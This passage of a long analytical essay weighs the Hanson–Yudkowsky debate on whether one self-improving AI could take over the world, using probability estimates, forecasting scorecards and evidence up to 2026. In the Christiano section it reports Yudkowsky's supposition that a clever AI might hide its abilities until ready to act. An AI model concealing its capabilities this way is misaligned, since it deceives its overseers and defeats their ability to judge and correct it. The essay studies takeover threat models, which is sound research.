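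Häggström enjoyed the dialogue but had a nagging feeling that it resembled a trick popular with pseudoscientists, who point out that people laughed at Galileo too. How much the human example proves depends on how many changes in brains led nowhere. Millions of species evolved nervous systems, but only one built cities. The precedent shows that a local takeover can happen, which makes an estimate of nearly zero hard to defend, but it does not show that such takeovers are common. It also concerns a whole species, within which useful ideas spread from person to person.

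In his first comment of the debate, Yudkowsky said that no one should believe a project could take over the world unless it was about as big an innovation as brains, farming or industry. He added that farming set too low a standard. But the size of an innovation does not determine who benefits from it. Farming, for example, was an enormous innovation that spread to almost everyone.

Yudkowsky had a better argument about knowledge. Hanson thought one team could not quickly collect the huge stock of knowledge a mind needs. Yudkowsky replied that a well-designed mind would learn efficiently enough from a few programmers at first, and later from the mass of electronic data. By 2008 the web held a large share of what people had written down, and a project could read it without trading with anyone. This weakens Hanson's argument that an AI would depend on other firms, although rivals could read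 the same web.

The change in the causes of growth also favored Yudkowsky. Every growth rate Hanson used came from a world in which animals or humans did the thinking, and nobody knew whether the pattern would hold once AI did it. This ignorance was a reason to avoid both very low and very high estimates.

Häggström was somewhat more convinced by Yudkowsky's arguments than by Hanson's through most of the book, but he said he did not know who was right. Comparing their styles of thinking, he was most struck that Hanson preferred to extend trends, while Yudkowsky explained mechanisms and worked out their consequences. He likened this to the climate debate, in which scientists model the causes of warming and deniers point to a single series of temperatures. He then called the comparison unfair to Hanson, and even more unfair to climate science, whose models have far better support than Yudkowsky's.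 A reader can agree with all this and still think a local takeoff unlikely, because a good mechanism at each step does not make the whole sequence probable.

### One estimate from two views

Suppose an observer gives Hanson's view a weight of 70% and Yudkowsky's 30%, and uses the two figures in "Setting the Stage", 1% and 10%. The combined chance is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%.

Hanson's own doubts support weights in this range. He put the chance that the growth pattern would fail between 1/4 and 1/2. If the observer relied on Yudkowsky's figure whenever the pattern failed, the combined chance would be between 3.3% and 5.5%. This is generous to Yudkowsky, since the pattern could also fail because growth never sped up again.

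Since Yudkowsky himself called a fast local takeoff "likely", the last column tries 60% in place of Hanson's guess of 10%:

| Weights, Hanson to Yudkowsky | With Yudkowsky at 10% | With Yudkowsky at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| 80:20 | 2.8% | 12.8% |
| 70:30 | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| 50:50 | 5.5% | 30.5% |
| 30:70 | 7.3% | 42.3% |

The larger figure dominates the average. If Hanson had said 0.1% instead of 1%, the average would fall only from 3.7% to about 3.1%, but raising Yudkowsky's figure from 10% to 60% would multiply it by five. Someone can therefore raise such an average a lot just by being confident, which is why Yudkowsky's forecasting record matters. For someone who discounts his "likely" because of that record, 10% is a reasonable figure.

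The result also depends on the method of averaging. A plain average suits someone who thinks one of the two men understands the problem but doesn't know which. Another common method averages the logarithms of the odds. With weights of 70:30, it gives about 2% for the first column and 4% for the second. A few percent is a fair summary for a sudden takeover by a single AI written by programmers, and the estimates are too rough for decimal places to be meaningful. The chance of any local takeover was somewhat higher, because it also includes ems and slower takeoffs with visible early stages.

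Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, suggests relying on the advice of different views rather than on their probabilities. An observer who followed him would look for a plan that gave weight to both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's recommendations. This is easy for safety research, since both men wanted somebody to do it.

### What a small chance could justify

By the earlier calculation, reducing a 1% danger by a thousandth saves 67,000 lives on average. If a program of ten researchers did this over ten years for $10 million, it would cost about $150 per life saved. US government agencies were then willing to spend around $7 million to prevent one death.

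The result depends on numbers that nobody had measured. If the research removed only a millionth of the danger, each life would cost $150,000, which is still a good use of money. If the danger was also 0.01% instead of 1%, the cost would rise to about $15 million, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Hanson said "less than 1%" without giving a lower limit, so his figure alone does not show that the research was worthwhile. His view that somebody should do it suggests he did not think the chance was negligible.

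Yudkowsky himself had warned against giving weight to tiny probabilities. His essay "But There's Still a Chance, Right?", as summarized in *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries*, argues that an event can be too improbable to be worth tracking, even though calculating its probability makes it feel important. A 1% chance is far larger than that. It was about an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident, a risk people wear seat belts to reduce.

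A bigger worry is that people can write "1%" when they mean "very unlikely" and have no evidence. Someone who gave 1% to each of a thousand imagined disasters would expect ten of them to happen, so most such guesses must be far too high. A local takeoff had more support than most of these disasters: a worked-out mechanism, a precedent in human evolution, and a well-informed critic who had spent weeks looking for faults and still thought the danger deserved some research.

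Safety work can also do harm. If it is expected to reduce a small danger by a thousandth, an equal chance of making the danger a thousandth worse cancels the benefit. Research on how to test an AI's values was unlikely to backfire. A secret project to build the first self-improving AI could easily have done so, by starting a race or by succeeding before its builders understood the AI's goals. The case for safety research in 2008 was therefore much stronger than the case for the Singularity Institute's hope of building the AI itself.

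Hanson's complaint about attention was fair, but it concerned how many people should work on this scenario. In 2008 only a handful did, and adding a few more would have taken little from work on climate change or pandemics. The complaint was stronger when applied to the readers of Overcoming Bias, few of whom were thinking carefully about the distant future. If most of those few studied one scenario with a chance of a few percent, hardly anyone would be left to work on who would control the first ems, or what would happen to human property in a world of many competing AIs.

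## What later AI progress shows about the two positions

Neither man described the route AI has taken since 2008. Researchers trained large neural networks on human writing and found that much the same design kept improving with more data and computing power. Nobody built a mind from a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky hoped to do, or by scanning a brain or entering knowledge fact by fact. Hanson's expectations fit what happened somewhat better than Yudkowsky's did. But Yudkowsky's main claim was about what happens once AI does its own research, and that stage has only just begun.

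### A scorecard from 2023

The most detailed comparison is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a long 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. It identifies forecasts in the ebook that could be checked against the next fifteen years. For each one, it compares how surprised a person who believed Hanson and a person who believed Yudkowsky would have been by events.

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of *p* and it happens, their surprise can be measured as log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 3.3 bits at 10%. Hanson and Yudkowsky attached almost no numbers to these forecasts, so the author had to judge from their wording how surprised each should have been. Many of the objections in the comments are about those judgments.

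The author considered five forecasts fairly easy to judge and decided two of them in Yudkowsky's favor. Yudkowsky had dismissed Cyc, the hand-built database that Hanson admired, and modern systems don't need it. Hanson partly conceded this in 2011, when he wrote that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind. Yudkowsky had also expected AI to arrive before ems. The author gave this forecast little weight because both men had said they were very unsure about dates. It deserves more weight now, since AI systems do part of the research at leading AI companies and nobody has emulated a human brain. Yudkowsky deserves less credit on the method that produced these systems, because he had rejected neural networks.

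The other three favored Hanson. Yudkowsky had thought AIs would struggle to share what they learned, even if the same programmers had built them. Since then the field has settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. Programmers routinely reuse a network trained for one job on another job, or add vision to a language model. They can also merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

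Commenters strongly disputed this judgment. Averaging requires networks that began training from a common starting point, which models from rival companies do not have. One commenter would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train new systems from scratch and discard the old ones. Others replied that one model can learn from another's output, and that hobbyists were already training small models on text from OpenAI's GPT-4. Learning from output matters more to the debate than averaging, because it works between competitors who share no code. Hanson still wins the point, but by less than the post suggests.

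The author also credited Hanson with expecting improvements in one project to help others. For example, a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. One commenter suspected that this misread Yudkowsky, and was probably right. Yudkowsky was writing about changes an AI makes to its own code, while the evidence concerns improvements that people found and often published.

Later progress supports Hanson most clearly on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps a 1996 one. The boom in neural networks began in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger image-recognition network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000. Someone who had believed Yudkowsky would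 not have expected progress to need so much hardware.

Commenters objected that algorithms had improved quickly too. One thought that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would have helped more than sending today's chips. Another noted that a trained language model could run on a laptop. The author answered that such small models were much weaker than the best ones and could not go on learning, whereas Yudkowsky had meant a mind that matched a human. Yudkowsky has attributed the reliance on computing power to the limits of human researchers. If he is right, a much smarter AI might still find a way to run a mind on an old desktop. Nobody has tested that, but he was wrong about how humans would develop AI.

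The author concluded that Hanson's record looked a little better, but that the two might be equal if the Cyc forecast were given a lot of weight. The score of three to two overstates Hanson's lead. As the author noted, the forecast about shared improvements is similar to the one about shared knowledge, so counting both credits Hanson twice for much the same insight.

| Question | Call in 2023 | Standing in December 2026 |
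|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky, more clearly |
| Will AI or ems come first? | Yudkowsky, slightly | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| Can AIs share what they learn? | Hanson | Hanson, mainly because models can learn from each other's output |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Hanson | Hanson for those people find, open for those AIs find |
| Is computing power as important as algorithms? | Hanson | Hanson, more clearly |
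| Does AI need human knowledge? | Hard to call, leaning to Hanson | Hanson for broad models, less so in mathematics and code |
| Will progress need a few big insights or many small ones? | Hard to call, leaning to Hanson | Hard to call |

The answer to the last question depends heavily on interpretation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor through hundreds of small changes, which sounds like Hanson's view. A commenter replied that the transformer was one simple idea and that most of the gain since had come from using more computing power. He or she also predicted that somebody would soon match GPT-4 with very simple code. Another commenter thought a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still argue about how it turned out.

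### AlphaGo Zero and the value of human knowledge

In October 2017 Google's AI lab DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It studied no human games, used one neural network instead of the two in earlier versions, and passed the best humans after three days. Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that this favored his side. Hanson had expected the need for accumulated knowledge to slow down any one project, yet the program had done without centuries of Go expertise and played better as a result. DeepMind had also pulled ahead without buying parts from a market of specialized suppliers. And in about two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far beyond human level, without the kind of self-improvement Yudkowsky had described.

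Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this as a sign that reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own position was. But the two disagreed on several questions, and the evidence doesn't favor the same side on all of them. AlphaGo Zero improved faster than Yudkowsky's position suggested, while AI's growing need for hardware fit Hanson's view better.

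Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like the standard methods for sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Such tools have long given superhuman performance on narrow tasks. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of these tools, so finding another one is little evidence about whether one team could outdo the whole economy. Several readers found this too defensive. One counted AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth success for the same technique, after image recognition and Atari games, and thought a pattern was forming.

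Hanson also replied that the best way to judge whether strong, broad systems need complexity is to see how complex they are once somebody builds them. Large language models are the first artificial systems to which this test clearly applies, and the result is mixed. Their design is simple enough to explain in a few pages, and it handles law, chemistry and programming without a separate module for each, which counts against Hanson's belief that simple, general tools would not be enough. But a model with this design can do little until it has been trained on an enormous amount of human knowledge. According to the 2023 scorecard, one Google model's technical paper credited eighteen people for work on data, more than for work on architecture.

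Hanson was right that a capable mind needs a great deal of content, and Yudkowsky was right that one general system could absorb it without programmers building in each skill. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that a well-designed AI would learn from the mass of electronic data. Since about 2024, companies have also trained their models by trial and error on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, except that the models start from human text.

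In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky claimed to have come off better than Hanson "compared to the way that history went". He thought AlphaGo had surprised people with gradualist views, and suspected that they had found the smooth trend only afterward. A commenter objected that the forecasts were too loosely worded to support a track record. Yudkowsky's claim holds for Cyc, ems and how quickly AI became general, but it is wrong for hardware and the spread of knowledge.

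### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, became the main defender of gradual change after Hanson. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is nearly always easier to make than the real thing, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI first, and it will already transform the world.

Christiano turned this into a testable forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, while the world economy now grows at around 3%. He put the chance that he was wrong at about one in three, and forecasters on the website Metaculus gave his forecast a 69% chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

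"Gradual" in this sense can still be very fast. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A four-year doubling is followed by doublings of two years, one year, six months and so on, which together take only another four years. Growth would be explosive, and Christiano's forecast would still come true.

Yudkowsky gave two practical reasons to expect the forecast to fail. Governments can delay useful products such as self-driving cars but may not be able to delay a dangerous AI, and a clever AI might hide its abilities until it is ready to act. He also denied that the underlying progress would be smooth. He argued that a nuclear pile that multiplies neutrons by 0.999 behaves quite differently from one that multiplies them by 1.001. He also compared the arrival of the first self-improving AI to the move from chimpanzees to humans.

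Christiano had a good answer about chimpanzees. Natural selection did not select them for skill at science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies do try to make their products useful, and would already have made any such easy change. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department, then sells millions as soon as it has one.

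They also disagreed about whether AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come well before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's argument assumed a gap of five years when it might be five days. Events have favored Christiano on this point. AI has given researchers modest but growing help for about five years, since OpenAI released Codex, a model that helped programmers write code, in 2021.

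Christiano's forecast about output remains open, because no four-year doubling has happened. *Import AI 459*, a newsletter by Anthropic cofounder Clark (2026), describes a paper by economists who found the American "AI economy" growing at 2,000% a year and tried to explain why this is so hard to see in national statistics. The economist Jones argues in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese version of a journal article, that the tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back the rest. He thinks growth could eventually pass 5% a year if AI automates nearly all of those tasks. At 5% the economy doubles every fourteen years, far too slowly for Christiano's forecast. Jones is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, a job he discussed only after finishing the article.

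The outcome could also fit neither side neatly. If AI research speeds up much sooner than the rest of the economy, AI could improve gradually by every technical measure and still arrive before economic output has doubled over a four-year period. Christiano's forecast would then be wrong, although he would be right that the technology improved gradually.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one nearer-term question to disagree about. In February 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to a statement reproduced on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that experimental models from both companies reached the gold standard in July 2025, and that OpenAI said its model was not built specially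 for the contest. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability Christiano had, which is enough to move an undecided person from 50% to 67% in Yudkowsky's favor on how fast AI mathematics would improve. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff. The models solved five of the six problems, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. AI has since gone far beyond olympiad mathematics.

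Christiano is a gradualist, but he warned in a November 2026 interview that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive very soon. The blogger Zvi, who mentions the interview in *AI #195* (2026), thinks they could arrive within a year but might not.

### What Hanson has said since

Hanson grew less worried as AI improved. In a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk because people would understand the problem better later. This fits his old complaint that foom attracted too much attention, though in 2008 he had stressed that somebody should work on it.

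Hanson restated his position in 2023, soon after chatbots became popular. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that the economy will probably enter a new transition "sometime in the next few centuries". He expected the transition to last about a decade, after which output might double every few months or faster. In 2008 he had expected it to take a few years at most, with output then doubling every week to every month, and thought it would be substantially overdue within a century. His forecast moved to a later and slower transition during fifteen years in which AI advanced faster than most experts expected.

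In 2023 Hanson gave mostly the same reasons as before. He wrote that three kinds of technology are each rare: those that advance in big jumps, those that improve abilities broadly, and powerful ones that a single project keeps secret for a long time. A takeover by one AI would need all three at once. He also thought a ten-year transition would give companies plenty of time to notice problems through ordinary testing, and that chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents people feared.

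Large language models are as broad as any technology so far, but rivals have soon matched each leading model, so secrecy has protected no one for long. The remark about chatbots has held up poorly, since three years later the same kind of model was carrying out long tasks on its own, including research on AI. A reader also questioned Hanson's claim that large parts of the world had shared in each earlier transition. The reader estimated that the human species began with a few thousand individuals in East Africa, and farming with at most a million people in Mesopotamia. On that view, even transitions that eventually reached everyone started in small areas, and the people they reached late often did badly.

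A LessWrong commenter warned against describing Hanson as someone who sees almost no danger, saying that he has put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%. Hanson is much less troubled than Yudkowsky by a future in which artificial descendants replace us, so the two men differ on what counts as a bad outcome. His web page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists AI risk among his recent subjects but gives falling birth rates and cultural drift as his current focus.

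Yudkowsky still believes the foom story and has become far more pessimistic about it. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, finds that roughly the first two-thirds of the book repeat an argument he and others made mostly between 2005 and 2008.

### Is one project pulling away?

On the evidence of late 2026, no project is far ahead of the others. Zvi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and trails it by only three points on another ranking. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leaders. These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading labs have stronger ones in private. Even so, a lab that was far ahead would have little reason to keep releasing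 products that only tie with its rival's.

In 2008 neither man applied Hanson's list of factors that widen or narrow a winner's lead to AI in detail, but the industry of 2026 makes this possible:

| Factor | AI in 2026 | Effect on the leader's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Firms need supplies from one another | Labs buy chips, data centers and electricity from other companies | Narrows it |
| Information leaks, and rivals copy it | Open-weight models follow within months | Narrows it |
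| Competitors share standards | Nearly all use transformers and similar chips | Narrows it |
| Competitors have very unequal resources | Only a few companies can afford the largest models | Widens it over most firms, but not over the closest rivals |
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Each lab's models help build their successors | Widens it, by an unknown amount |

Most of this favors Hanson. The need for chips and money is especially hard to reconcile with the "brain in a box in a basement" that Yudkowsky described in 2011. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its filing to sell shares, according to a Fortune report of November 2026. A company can't hide a project on this scale, and it depends on suppliers who also serve its competitors.

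Hanson imagined growth shared among a large community of developers, but the same costs have left only a handful of companies in two countries building the most capable systems. If those companies take off together, very few people could end up in control, even though no single project has outgrown the rest.

Labs that are nearly level today may also not stay that way. Suppose one lab is two months ahead and both labs' research becomes ten times as fast. If the follower still trails by two calendar months, it is now behind by twenty months of progress at the old pace. If progress speeds up enough, even a small lead in time could become a decisive lead in ability. Hanson recognized in 2008 that this was the difficult case for his view.

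### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI is now speeding up AI research enough for outsiders to estimate the effect. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published an assessment of Anthropic based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the estimate.

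GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites AI companies' own reports. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days.

These numbers are consistent only if AI also helps with the rest of the work. If about a quarter of research took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, the remaining three-quarters would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. This estimate is rough, because METR did not attribute the whole speedup to AI and a share of tasks is not the same as a share of working time. But it suggests that much of the gain comes from people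 working with AI, as Hanson would have expected, and that the part AI does alone is growing quickly, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

Later AI progress weakens Hanson's comparison with Douglas Engelbart's team. When AI helps to build better AI, the loop improves some of the minds doing the work, and it has already affected its own field much more than Engelbart's tools affected his team. But the loop is running in more than one company at once, which Yudkowsky's picture of a single project gave no reason to expect.

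Whether the loop will keep speeding up depends on the returns to research. In a simple model, AIs do all of a lab's research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time the total amount of research doubles, better software lets the same chips do research 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. If r is 0.7, the eleventh doubling takes eight times as long as the first. If r is 1.3, it takes an eighth as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

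A single doubling in pace cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 1, because Anthropic was also adding chips and staff, and people still did much of the work. GovAI finds preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. It notes that only thousands of researchers now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. The Astral Codex Ten essay mentions an opposing pattern from the history of science: a field needs exponentially more researchers to keep making discoveries at a constant rate. In AI so far, other influences seem to have outweighed this pattern.

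*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, an older forecast, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of AI research to being able to do all of it. It gives about a 10% chance that this would take less than a year, about 30% for less than three years, and about 70% for less than ten years. If Anthropic's 26% is a fair measure, AI reached the 20% starting point around the middle of 2026. A rise from 1% to 26% in five months suggests that the slower end of the forecast is too slow, though the last tasks may well be the hardest.

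Expert opinion has moved too. In 2008 Hanson relied partly on the doubts of senior AI researchers. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Hanson held that expert opinion should count, so he should now give more weight to a very fast takeoff, though the experts have not agreed that it would be local.

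### What remains untested

The current argument about self-improvement is mostly about speed. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) sums up the view of many people in AI safety in three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will change the world very shortly after they arrive. None of these claims requires one AI to get far ahead of the others, so Hanson could accept them all, except perhaps the dates, without changing his 2008 position.

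Skeptics dispute even the speed. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that this is the right question for AI safety. Smith had earlier published a guest essay arguing that no explosion is imminent. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, but has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job and that this makes them less useful.

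Yudkowsky has indicated roughly how capable an AI would have to be to test his claim. He has said he is confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would set off a foom, and less sure about anything weaker. In 2008 he wrote that programmers should not be able to push an AI smoothly past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion. Today's systems have passed that level in some fields, particularly mathematics, but remain worse than ordinary workers at other things. The smooth progress so far is awkward for him, but it doesn't refute him, because he was thinking of an AI that was strong in every field that matters for improving itself.

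The next few years could separate the two views more clearly. If Hanson is right, the leading labs should stay within months of one another even when AI does nearly all of their research, and a method that an AI finds in one lab should soon reach the others through leaks, hiring or rediscovery. Shortages of chips and experiments should also slow progress, but every competitor should be able to ease them by spending money. If Yudkowsky is right, one lab's systems should at some point stop needing outside ideas, and its rivals should fall further behind each month however much they spend. Both men would expect rapid improvement first, so that alone won't show who is right.

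### Why hindsight settles only part of the question

A sudden takeover by one AI would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky than its absence would be for Hanson. "Setting the Stage" gives the probability of such a takeover as 1% for Hanson and 10% for Yudkowsky. On those figures, a takeover would shift the odds toward Yudkowsky by about 10 to 1. If one never happens, the odds shift toward Hanson by 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. Reading Yudkowsky's "likely" as 60% raises the shift toward Hanson to about 2.5 to 1, which is still far from decisive. The absence of a takeover up to 2026 is even weaker evidence, because neither man thought one would happen before AI could do its own research.

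Both men were also right about some things for the wrong reasons. Yudkowsky correctly doubted that ems would come first, but he expected programmers to succeed by understanding intelligence, and they succeeded largely without understanding it. Hanson correctly stressed content and hardware, but he looked for the content in hand-typed facts. One commenter on the 2023 scorecard thought Hanson's admiration for Cyc showed that he would never have expected a single network to learn so much from raw text. In 2008 Hanson called something close to that "pure fantasy".

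The scorecard draws a general lesson in Hanson's favor, to distrust concepts that have not yet made successful predictions. Hanson did base his forecasts about common standards and shared improvements on ordinary economics, and they did well. But he used much the same method when he favored ems over AI, and when he wrote in 2017 that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. Tested concepts let him predict how an AI industry would behave once it existed, but they were little help in predicting how soon it would arrive or what kind of machine it would be built on.
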